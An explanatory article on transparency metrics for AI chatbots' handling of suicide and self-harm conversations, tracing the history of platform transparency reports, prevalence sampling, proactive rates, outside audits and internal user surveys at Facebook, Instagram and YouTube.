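# Transparency metrics for how AI chatbots handle suicide and self-harm

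## What can be counted when a chatbot meets a person in crisis

Some people tell AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about suicidal thoughts. Up to one in eight adolescents in the United States use chatbots for mental health advice, according to data cited in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Transparency metrics are the figures a company publishes on how many chats involve suicide or self-harm, how often its software detects them, and how the chatbot replies. Internet platforms have issued transparency reports since 2010. AI companies began to publish figures on suicide and self-harm in 2025, and several US states will soon require them.

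A sensitive conversation is a chat in which a person shows signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another mental health crisis. A sensitive conversation is also an at-risk conversation if it meets a stated definition of suicide or self-harm risk, whether or not the company's system detected the risk.

### From the message to the outcome

Suppose an adult has spent an hour asking a chatbot about a job search, and then writes that their family would be better off without them. The message does not mention suicide, but Saltz and Leibowicz list the sense of being a burden among the implicit signs of risk, which are harder to detect than an open statement. Such cases can be counted by user, conversation or message. A person who comes back every night for a week is one user, seven conversations and perhaps several hundred messages. Some risk shows only in a pattern across messages, so a count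 of single messages would miss it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has updated it to recognize signs of harmful intent that build up within a conversation or across several. Only the user and the company can see these conversations.

The next step is detection, for which many products run a classifier. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes this in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) as a small AI model that scans active conversations. Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, uses a fast model to flag anything that might be relevant, then a slower one to weed out false alarms. A company can count the flags, but not every flag marks a person at risk. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk, for example, extends detection to users who want advice on helping somebody else and to fiction with significant themes of suicide.

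A failing response is a chatbot's answer that breaches a stated standard for at-risk conversations. Outsiders can count these too, by posing as a person in distress. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME on research of this kind, which found that the chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Testers cannot learn how often the same failure happens in production traffic, meaning conversations with real users.

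Detection and response can also fail independently within one product. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. (Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.) A language model picked out possible cases, and clinicians read those that Ash's classifier had not flagged. They confirmed that 80 of these conversations involved a person at risk. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had still pointed the person to crisis resources. It responded, for example, to one user's private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, which the classifier had missed. A report on the classifier alone would therefore show 80 failures, compared with three in a report on the whole system. The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their chats for research, and they may differ from other users.

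An intervention is anything the company's system does in response to risk. The most common is the crisis referral, a message or notice that points the user to a hotline or other crisis service. The system can also hand the conversation to a different model or alert other people. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send some chats with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they reply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name one person for the company to alert. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, with a target of under an hour for the review. Parents who have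 linked a teenager's account can receive similar warnings.

These steps produce counts of notices shown, chats moved to another model, and cases reviewed, along with the minutes until review and the share of reviews that end in an alert. Very little of this is visible from outside. The user sees the notice. The contact learns that suicide came up in a worrying way but gets no transcript, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. Only OpenAI knows how many cases the reviewers read and how many they set aside. The raw totals also depend on design choices that have little to do with risk. Alerts can go out only if the user enrolled a contact and the contact accepted within a week. Claude's crisis banner stays hidden for about two hours after each appearance, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, so a person in crisis for a whole evening may add only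 two banners to the total, while a novelist writing about suicide may add one.

What the person does next matters most but is hardest to count. A company could record clicks on a hotline link. Little can be tracked after that, because Anthropic passes no chat data to helplines, and helplines know little about what happens to their callers. The US government measures the capacity of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the time to answer, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) noted that call centers lack meaningful data on what support callers received and how they fared afterwards.

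Research on referrals suggests that people who see a hotline number often don't use it. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Their phone tool offered crisis services and addressed common doubts about them. It appeared 221 times, and participants responded to it 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. The researchers had set it to appear at any rating above 1 on a ten-point scale of suicidal intent, so some of those participants may not have needed a hotline. An earlier, much larger trial of a similar tool did find a 23% rise in the use of crisis services.

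*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, a Dutch trial on a suicide prevention website, tracked the use of a direct link to the helpline. About a third of respondents used the link, whether or not they had first read a text meant to lower their reluctance, and most of the others left the page. Some of those who left may have called later, but the researchers could not tell because the helpline is anonymous, according to the trial's protocol.

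### Degrees of risk

The number of at-risk conversations depends on where the definition draws its line. Clinicians in many settings use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a short set of plain questions that researchers at three US universities developed for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression. The Food and Drug Administration made it the standard for clinical trials in 2012, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. The review *Instruments to assess suicide risk* sets out its five levels of suicidal thinking:

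1. a wish to be dead
2. active but non-specific thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a method
4. suicidal intent
5. intent together with a plan

The levels mark real differences in danger. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), which introduced the scale, found that for adolescents whose worst past thoughts had included intent, with or without a plan, the risk of a later attempt was about four times the risk associated with current suicidal thoughts or higher depression ratings. Each hospital, school or army sets its own thresholds for action, because the scale does not define when someone counts as "at risk". If one chatbot company counts from level 1 and another from level 4, they will report very different numbers from identical traffic.

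The person in the example, who thinks the family would be better off, might be at level 1 or might not be on the scale at all. A clinician would ask, but a classifier has only what the person chose to write. Saltz and Leibowicz also stress that risk is not binary and that people move toward crisis and back, sometimes in a single conversation. A high rating does not mean that the person is likely to die by suicide. They quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A conversation is therefore "truly" at risk if a trained reader would place it above the stated line, whatever happens to the person later.

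Self-injury without suicidal intent should be counted separately from suicide risk. Clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury, and the C-SSRS records it under behavior, apart from the five levels of suicidal thinking. *A meta-analysis of co-occurrence of non-suicidal self-injury and suicide attempt* describes it as a way of coping with emotion rather than a milder suicide attempt, though a history of it is among the most consistent predictors of later suicidal behavior. Clinical treatment also differs. Intent is often hard to judge from text, and the review *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior* notes that even clinical studies define it in different ways. This explains why companies tend to combine the two categories. In the Ash audit, all three conversations that ended without crisis resources involved self-injury without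 suicidal intent, so the combined count of three failures hides the fact that none were in the suicide-risk category.

### Right and wrong flags

An activity count is a raw number of actions taken, such as referrals shown, with no denominator. A rate divides the number of cases of interest (the numerator) by the total number of cases where they could have occurred (the denominator). The table below sorts 1,000 imaginary conversations by whether they were at-risk and whether the classifier flagged them. At-risk conversations are far more common here than in real traffic, to keep the numbers simple.

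| | At-risk | Not at-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 964 | 968 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are at-risk, and a system flags 32 conversations, including 16 of those 20. Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are at-risk, here 2%. Measuring it over messages or users gives a different result. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly at-risk (16 of 32, or 50%). Recall is the share of at-risk conversations that the system flags (16 of 20, or 80%), and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. Specificity is the share of conversations without risk that the system doesn't flag (964 of 980, or about 98%). Specificity is high in this example even though half the flags are false alarms.

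Precision and recall trade off against each other. Suppose the company makes its classifier stricter, so that it flags 20 conversations, 14 of them at-risk. Precision rises to 70%, but recall falls to 70% and two more people go unnoticed. An activity count would show only a drop from 32 flags to 20. Companies usually favor recall. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that useful recall means tolerating some false positives, and Anthropic would rather show its banner to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does.

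Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. The company in the table can calculate its precision by reading the 32 flagged conversations, but to calculate its recall it must also find the four at-risk conversations among the 968 that weren't flagged. In real traffic, risk is much rarer, so the search takes far longer. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 of the Ash conversations, chosen at random, without telling them what the software had decided. The clinicians found six at-risk conversations. The language model that had screened chats for the audit had flagged all six, plus five others, which gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 55%. With only six cases, the true recall could be as low as 54%.

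### Three tests for a published figure

Outsiders can verify a chatbot's score on VERA-MH, an open-source test, because anyone with access to the chatbot can run the test again. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes how the test works. Software plays one of ten invented people, whose suicide risk ranges from none to immediate, for up to 20 turns of conversation, and language models grade the chatbot's replies. The study compared those grades with the ratings of six clinicians. OpenAI estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, but outsiders can't verify this figure because they can't go back to the conversations and recount.

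Figures from different providers are comparable if they measure the same thing. Stamatis and colleagues put the same 30 questions about suicide to Ash and six general-purpose models, using matched settings and one scoring rule. GPT-5.1 answered directly 68% of the time on average and Ash 11%. These percentages can be used to compare the models but not the products, because Ash ran without its classifier and banner. The number of banners shown per 1,000 users is not comparable across providers, because Claude's banner can be triggered by a short story, while Ash's appears only after a second model has confirmed a suicide risk.

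A figure is informative if a change in it shows whether people are better protected. The rate of direct answers is easy to compare but not very informative, because, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge, a low rate could reflect either good judgment about risk or a blanket reluctance to discuss the subject. The share of at-risk conversations that end without any crisis referral is more useful. If it falls while the definition of risk stays fixed, more people in danger were at least told where to find help. The total number of crisis referrals is not informative, because it could double from one year to the next if a company improved its detection, loosened its classifier, or doubled its users.

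## Voluntary platform reports from 2010 to 2022: government requests, removals and views

Activity counts are the oldest figures in transparency reports. In April 2010 Google launched an online map of government requests to hand over user data or take down content. In its announcement, *Greater transparency around government* (2010), Google promised new data every six months and argued that more transparency would lead to less censorship. The first figures covered the second half of 2009. According to *Google received 3,500 data requests from U.S. officials* (Corbin, 2010), US authorities had made 3,580 requests for user data, and only one other country had made more.

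The number of requests was a poor guide to the amount of surveillance. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed Google's tool but pointed out that a single subpoena for millions of records would add one to the total. The figures covered only criminal investigations, and the law barred Google from disclosing how many National Security Letters it received, although the government was issuing more than 50,000 of these secret demands for records every year.

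The practice spread after 2013, when the Snowden disclosures named companies that were aiding government surveillance. Facebook published its first report on government requests that August, according to *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023) by its parent company, Meta. In 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act authorized companies to report on requests from intelligence agencies, and almost all the major online services then began to publish figures, according to *A Spotlight on Transparency* by the think tank New America. About 70 internet and telecommunications companies have published regular reports since 2010, by the count in the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *History of Transparency Reports*.

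Christopher Parsons of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied whether these reports had any effect. He found that Canadian telecommunications companies published the number of requests but little to help readers judge its significance (*Christopher Parsons on the effectiveness of telecommunications transparency reports*, Citizen Lab, 2015). In a news story carried by MacSurfer, he said the reports "can keep secret as much as they reveal". A rise from 10,000 requests to 12,000, for example, could reflect more surveillance, more customers, or an agency splitting one large request into many small ones.

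In a later paper, discussed in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017), Parsons examined whether the reports changed what companies and governments do. He judged them only partly effective because, although companies disclosed more, governments did not necessarily reveal more about their own activities. Ballard and Parsons (2022), in *Mixed traditions*, compared reports from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and argued that effective ones are verifiable and evolve in scope. Reported government requests can in principle be checked against any records kept by the agencies that sent them, but nobody outside the company has a full record of the posts a platform removes under its own rules.

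### Removals

Public demand for information gradually shifted from government requests to the platforms' own decisions. In 2015, the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report on how it enforced its own policies. YouTube followed in 2018, reporting how many videos it had removed, how it had first identified them, and why it removed them. Facebook's first report, in May 2018, covered six types of content, which did not yet include suicide and self-injury. Such reports were still rare. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on what they disclose, found that only four companies in its index, including Facebook, published data on what they removed for breaking their rules.

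The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of civil society organizations and academics published in 2018, set out what such reports should contain. They called for companies to publish the number of posts removed and accounts suspended, broken down by the rule violated, the format of the content, and who or what had flagged it. They also called for companies to tell each affected user which rule the content had broken, and to offer an appeal to a person who had not made the original decision. The principles were mainly about fairness to people whose posts were removed, and the original version did not call for an estimate of how much harmful content remained.

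Removal totals depend on how a platform counts content. In 2018, Facebook counted the removal of a post with four photos as one piece of content (Schultz and Rosen, *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2018). By the end of 2021, it counted the same removal as five, one for the post and one for each photo, while Instagram counted such a removal as one (Meta, *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting*, 2022). In the first quarter of 2021, YouTube removed 9.6 million individual videos and 2.2 million channels that held another 59 million videos, so either 9.6 million or about 69 million would be a defensible total.

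Companies also miscount. In July 2019 Facebook found that its systems had not correctly logged actions taken within a few milliseconds of each other, such as removing a post and the photo in it. It revised its removal counts and related figures for three quarters (Facebook, *Information quality processes for Community Standards violations metrics*, 2019). Outsiders could not have found this error because they never see the logs.

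Even a correct count of removals is ambiguous, because it can rise when people post more harmful material or when detection improves. Schultz and Rosen gave the example of spammers who post the same malicious link 10 million times. Once Facebook detects the link, it removes 10 million posts, and the count rises sharply although detection has not improved. The next quarter, the count may fall sharply even if detection has improved. Instagram's count of hateful posts rose from about 808,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 3.3 million in the second, and Facebook's vice president of integrity, Guy Rosen, attributed the increase largely to automated detection, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*.

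A platform can also widen the category it counts. Facebook's early figures on terrorist propaganda covered only al-Qaeda, ISIS and their affiliates. In late 2019 the company began to include every terrorist organization (Rosen, 2019, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*). That would have raised the total even if posting and moderation had not changed.

A fall in removals is also hard to interpret. In early 2025, after a policy change, Meta removed less content overall, while violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Someone looking only at removals might have concluded that the platform had become safer.

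### The proactive rate

Facebook also published a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. The company used this rate to indicate how well it detected violations. The denominator includes only content that Facebook eventually found, so the rate does not measure recall, the share of all violating content that was found. For example, if 1,000 posts break a rule, Facebook finds 99 itself, a user reports one more, and nobody notices the other 900, the proactive rate is 99% and recall is 10%.

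Schultz and Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate omits violations that Facebook never detected, and that people may see a lot of harmful content even when the rate is 99%. They noted that the rate can fall if users get better at reporting, even though that would be an improvement. The rate also depends on how Facebook assigns credit. If a user reports a whole page and moderators then find forbidden posts on it, Facebook counts those posts as found proactively unless somebody had reported them individually.

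The two measures are easy to confuse. In *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, YouTube wrote that automated flagging could detect 94% of all violative content on the platform. That figure is almost certainly a share of the videos YouTube caught, rather than recall, because the report behind the announcement tracked how YouTube had first identified the videos it removed.

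A proactive rate would be even less useful for chatbots. Thousands of viewers may be able to report a public post about self-harm, but a private conversation usually has only one person in it, who is unlikely to report their own messages. Nearly every known case would therefore be one the company found itself, and the rate would be close to 100% no matter how many people the classifier missed.

### How platforms estimate what people see

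Facebook's preferred metric was the prevalence of rule-breaking content, measured as a share of views rather than posts. In a *Hard Questions* blog post, its head of analytics reasoned that the total impact of bad content is the number of times people see it multiplied by the harm of each view (Schultz, 2018). Facebook could count views, but Schultz admitted that it could not quantify the harm. Prevalence therefore treats every view within a category as equally harmful. This is a strong assumption for suicide and self-injury, where the same post may barely affect one viewer and endanger another.

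The company estimates prevalence as follows:

1. It defines a view. On Facebook, a view happens when a post appears on somebody's screen, or when they click to enlarge a photo or video.
2. It draws a random sample of views. A post that people have seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with a single view.
3. It samples more heavily in places where violations are more likely, such as certain groups. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.
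4. Reviewers read or watch each sampled item and label it as violating or not. By 2022 at least two people labelled every item, and a third settled any disagreement.
5. Analysts weight the results to reflect all views, and publish a range to show the uncertainty that comes from sampling.

The weighting matters because the sample deliberately over-represents risky items. Suppose 90% of views are in low-risk areas and 10% in high-risk areas, and reviewers label 500 views from each. They find one violation among the low-risk views (0.2%) and 20 among the high-risk ones (4%). The raw share in the sample is 21 in 1,000, or 2.1%. The correct estimate weights each rate by its area's share of views, which gives 90% of 0.2% plus 10% of 4%, or 0.58%.

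YouTube has tracked the same kind of figure since 2017 and published it from 2021 as the violative view rate. It excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the method, which he describes in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). A classifier gives each video a risk score between 0 and 1. YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, plus a fifth for videos too new to have one. Every day it draws a random sample from each band for trained reviewers to label. It adjusts the sample size for each band based on the violation rates of the previous 90 days. The quarterly figure is an average of the daily estimates, weighted by each day's views.

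| Quarter | Violative view rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.72% | not available |
| Q1 2020 | 0.19% | ±0.015 |
| Q2 2020 | 0.20% | ±0.015 |
| Q3 2020 | 0.17% | ±0.010 |
| Q4 2020 | 0.18% | ±0.010 |
| Q1 2021 | 0.18% | ±0.010 |

The 2017 figure comes from a news story, *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat*, and the other figures come from Barnett. YouTube attributed the drop of more than 70% since 2017 largely to its investment in machine learning.

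These small margins require a lot of labelling. Barnett modelled a typical day with 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.2%. A simple random sample of that size would contain about eight violating views. Even with the five bands, the estimate for a single day had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, which means a margin of error of roughly 0.11 points, more than half the rate. Averaging over 91 days reduces the margin to about 0.011 points, close to what YouTube published, but requires more than 350,000 labelled views per quarter.

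The main advantage of sampling is that it does not depend on the company detecting violations first. A video that a classifier misses can still appear in the sample, where a reviewer can recognize it as a violation. Facebook compared this to an air quality station that measures the concentration of a pollutant. As Facebook (2019) explained, harmful content may reach people because the company finds it too late, takes too long to review it, wrongly leaves it up, or never finds it at all. Prevalence captures all four cases, including the last two, which removal counts omit.

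But the result still depends on the rule and on the people who apply it. The violative view rate measures only how well YouTube enforces its own policies, as the news story on its launch pointed out, and the company allowed some obviously troubling videos to stay up. If YouTube permitted everything, its rate would be zero. When it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, the rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Reviewers can also affect the figure. In late 2025 the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed this in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

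Platforms also leave some views out of their estimates. Facebook's first estimates excluded comments, search results and some less prominent parts of the site. By 2022 the sampled areas accounted for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, but the samples still did not cover every language. Barnett called YouTube's method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound" but did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions or see the underlying data and code.

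### Suicide and self-injury as an upper limit

Facebook first published figures on suicide and self-injury in November 2019. Its rules banned content that depicted or encouraged either, and the company put a warning screen over some permitted material, such as certain posts about recovery. The table combines Rosen's figures for 2019 with those in Meta's 2022 management report. "Content acted on" measures the company's activity.

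| | Q2 2019 | Q3 2019 | Q4 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, content acted on | 2 million | 2.5 million | 6.1 million |
| Facebook, proactive rate | 96.1% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Instagram, content acted on | 835,000 | 845,000 | 7.8 million |
| Instagram, proactive rate | 77.8% | 79.1% | 98.4% |
| Prevalence, each platform | not published | at most 0.04% | at most 0.05% |

Facebook could estimate a range for more common violations. *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019), for example, estimated that 11 to 14 of every 10,000 views contained forbidden nudity or sexual activity. For suicide and self-injury content, Facebook's samples contained so few violating views, sometimes none, that it could only state an upper limit. Rosen warned that this limit might move by a few hundredths of a percentage point without any real change on the platform.

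As a result, it is hard to tell from the figures whether users became safer. Between the third quarter of 2019 and the end of 2021, the number of items that Instagram acted on rose about ninefold, while the upper limit on prevalence went from 0.04% to 0.05%. True prevalence could have risen tenfold, from 0.004% to 0.04%, without exceeding the limit. Instagram may have acted on more items because people posted far more of this material and it caught most of it, or because detection improved while the amount stayed the same, as the rise in the proactive rate suggests. Facebook had also recently strengthened its self-harm policies when it published the first figures.

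An upper limit of 0.05% can also sound more reassuring than it should, since it allows up to 500,000 violating views per billion. Because prevalence is an average over all views, it does not indicate whether the violating views were spread across many users or concentrated among a few vulnerable teenagers. Internal user surveys that later became public were much less reassuring.

The figures on mistaken removals are equally hard to interpret. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook restored 95,300 pieces of suicide and self-injury content that it had removed or covered, although users had appealed only about 200 such decisions. Nearly all the corrections must therefore have come from the company's own checks. Instagram restored only about 600 pieces, although it had acted on more content than Facebook. It may have made fewer mistakes or done less to find them. New America's *Digging into Facebook's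 Fourth Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2019) welcomed the addition of Instagram data in the November 2019 report but criticized Facebook for still omitting key metrics.

### Two outside checks

Facebook twice asked outsiders to examine its figures. In 2018 it set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group (DTAG), made up of seven academics from fields including law, criminology and economics. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale chaired it. The members received a fixed fee before they wrote their report, so the payment could not depend on their conclusions, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019).

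Facebook asked the group whether the published metrics were accurate and meaningful. The members received confidential descriptions of how the company sampled and labelled content, along with more detailed breakdowns of the figures. They could also question Facebook's engineers and data scientists. But they had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics, according to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019).

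By Facebook's account, the group found the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to the way law enforcement measures crime. Plumb (2019), in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, wrote that the group also considered Facebook's system for auditing its moderators' accuracy well designed "if executed as described". The members could not see whether Facebook followed that design.

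The group's 15 recommendations were more critical than its overall verdict. It wanted Facebook to publish accuracy rates, prevalence for separate groups of users, and anonymized or aggregated versions of the underlying data. It also suggested that the metrics reflect how serious each violation was. Facebook replied that accuracy was hard to define because reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules. That is a fair point, but Facebook could measure and publish how often reviewers disagree.

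DTAG also recommended that Facebook report the content it acted on as a proportion of all the violating content it estimated to exist, which is close to recall. Facebook could not calculate this from its existing sample. The sample consisted of views, so it rarely included posts that few people saw and never included posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them. Facebook would have needed to sample and label posts separately, and it decided that this was not a priority. A chatbot company can estimate both prevalence and recall from a single random sample of conversations, as in the Ash audit, because each conversation normally has one user.

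The second check was a formal examination by the accounting firm EY, which Meta chose in November 2020. Testing ran from October 2021 to March 2022 and covered Meta's internal controls over its enforcement report and the calculation of the figures for the last quarter of 2021. The controls included rules on who could access the measurement systems. Meta also calculated each metric at least twice, with separate software, and investigated any difference above 0.1%, according to a summary from Meta (2022). EY concluded in May 2022 that Meta's statements about its controls and calculations were fair "in all material respects".

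EY could therefore confirm that Meta had added up its data correctly, but its opinion explicitly excluded Meta's policies and how Meta identified, labelled and acted on violating content. EY also expressed no opinion on the appendix in which Meta described how it calculated the metrics, and noted that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results. If content reviewers had routinely missed coded references to self-harm, the true prevalence would have been higher than the published figure, and EY could still have reached the same conclusion.

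### The critics and the platforms' case

Academic critics questioned whether totals were the right information to publish. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor and co-authors, 2019) drew on survey responses from people whose posts or accounts had been removed by platforms. These users often did not know what they had done wrong or how the platform had reached its decision. Suzor and co-authors argued that aggregate statistics could not give users this information, and that platforms should explain individual decisions and give independent researchers large-scale access to data. Checking whether a platform has applied its rules correctly and consistently requires access to individual decisions.

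Urman and Makhortykh (2023) compared different companies' transparency reports and found that the contents varied widely and that none fully complied with the Santa Clara Principles. Reid, Ringel and Pendleton suggest a reason in *Transparency reports as CSR reports*, which groups transparency reports with the corporate social responsibility reports that companies publish about their charitable or environmental work. Such reports lend a company legitimacy, and no regulator sets their contents, so each company can decide what to include.

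The platforms had reasonable arguments for their choice of metrics. Some people wanted them to report how quickly they removed harmful content. Schultz replied that a post seen a million times in 10 minutes does far more damage than one seen 10 times in 30 minutes, and YouTube made the same argument for its violative view rate. A target for speed could also encourage moderators to remove posts without considering them carefully. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, added that besides removing posts, Facebook shows some to fewer people, which reduces prevalence but does not appear in a count of removals. Rosen reported that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about five views in every 10,000.

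The companies also pointed out that they used these figures to run their businesses. Facebook described prevalence as the number it held itself accountable to, and YouTube called the violative view rate its primary metric for responsibility work. This counts in their favor, since a company has less reason to deceive itself than the public, but it doesn't make the figures verifiable. The platforms made a strong case that views are more informative than removals, but they largely didn't answer the critics' demand for data that outsiders could check.

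### Where voluntary reporting stands in 2026

The large platforms still publish these reports, but Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move from quarterly to semiannual reports in 2026, citing the growing number of reports that regulators require. The data are still broken down by quarter. The same reports include Meta's latest count of government requests, which was 374,516 for the first half of 2025. More than three-quarters of the US requests came with an order that forbade Meta to tell the user.

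The main addition is precision, which Meta began to publish more than six years after DTAG asked for accuracy rates. Meta estimates it from samples of the content it acted on, according to its *Precision metric*. The first published figures were over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026 they averaged about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These averages cover all types of content, so precision may be much lower for difficult categories such as self-injury. Meta introduced the metric after deciding to allow more speech on its platforms, and presents it as a measure of excessive removals. It has not added a comparable figure for recall.

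AI models have also begun to do the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples views every day and has a language model label them. The team checks the model against examples with trusted labels. This makes measurement much faster and could make larger samples affordable, which would help in measuring rare harms. Outsiders then also need to know how often the model is wrong, and whether it tends to miss the same content as the company's detection system.

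Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In the following report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.07–0.08%, down from 0.10–0.11%. Meta credited language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. That may well be right, but a company that changes its measuring tool and its enforcement at about the same time should publish measurements from both the old and new tools for at least one period, so that readers can tell how much of the change is real.

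Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide a prevalence figure for misinformation in the same way as for bullying and harassment. Suicide and self-injury still has its own page in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, with the same five metrics as in 2019: prevalence, content acted on, proactive rate, appeals and restored content. But the category now also includes eating disorders, so its totals are no longer comparable with those Facebook first published.

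## What internal surveys and court records showed about self-harm content, 2021 to 2026

Facebook's internal figures could look much worse than its public ones. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to journalists and US authorities. According to an estimate in one document, Facebook acted on only 3–5% of the hate speech on its platform, while its public reports gave a proactive rate of about 97%. Both figures could be right, because the proactive rate leaves out everything Facebook never found. Facebook replied in Rosen's 2021 post on hate speech that prevalence was the more important figure.

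Arturo Bejar, another former insider, questioned prevalence as a metric. He led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a Senate subcommittee that whenever reports of harm emerged, Meta talked about prevalence "as if that was the only relevant issue". He saw a wide gap between the company's narrow definition of prevalence and the distress people experienced on its platforms.

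### What users said had happened to them

Much of Bejar's evidence came from a recurring survey known inside Meta as BEEF, short for "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback", according to The Record. It asked about 238,000 Instagram users what they had experienced in the previous week. Among users aged 13 to 15, 21.8% said they had been bullied, 39.4% said they had felt worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others ("negative comparison"), and about 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances.

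The survey differs from published prevalence in almost every element of its design:

| | Published prevalence | Internal survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Views | Users |
| Period | A single view | The previous seven days |
| Who decides what counts | Reviewers who apply Meta's rules | The user |
| Results by age | No | Yes |

Surveys also showed that users reported little of this to Meta. According to Bejar, 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience in any given week, 1% of them reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, then, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and one would see the content removed.

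The number of reports depends partly on the reporting tool. During Bejar's first period at Facebook, only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed an early version of the questions the company asked teenagers who wanted help with bullying. A later version had more steps but covered a wider range of problems, and 82% completed it. A platform could therefore receive far more reports after improving its form, even if its users were no worse off.

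Not all of the 5,100 bad experiences can be treated as failures to enforce the rules, because in the same period well over 90% of the problems that people reported to Facebook did not technically violate its policies. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to Facebook's staff. Bejar concluded that rules about content miss most of what hurts people. Readers therefore can't use a survey of bad experiences to judge how well a platform enforces its rules.

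### Surveys about self-harm

Bejar's testimony gave no figure for self-harm, but British researchers have since asked young people about it directly. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention charity, surveyed children about six large platforms, including Instagram and TikTok. The results depended heavily on how the survey described the content:

| Type of content | Share of children who saw it |
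|---|---|
| About feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal | 22% |
| Shows self-harm | 11% |
| Makes self-harm seem normal, appealing or cool | 7% |
| Encourages or promotes self-harm | 5% |

Any of the last three rows could appear in a headline about "self-harm content", and the highest figure is more than double the lowest. The first row probably includes many posts that platforms allow, such as people's descriptions of their own despair.

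Survey results also depend on the period covered. Researchers at Oxford's Department of Psychiatry analyzed a 2025 survey of more than 32,000 students in England aged 11 to 18, which covered the previous month rather than the previous week. One in three had seen self-harm content online in that month, and two-thirds of those had come across it through algorithmic suggestions in their social media feeds.

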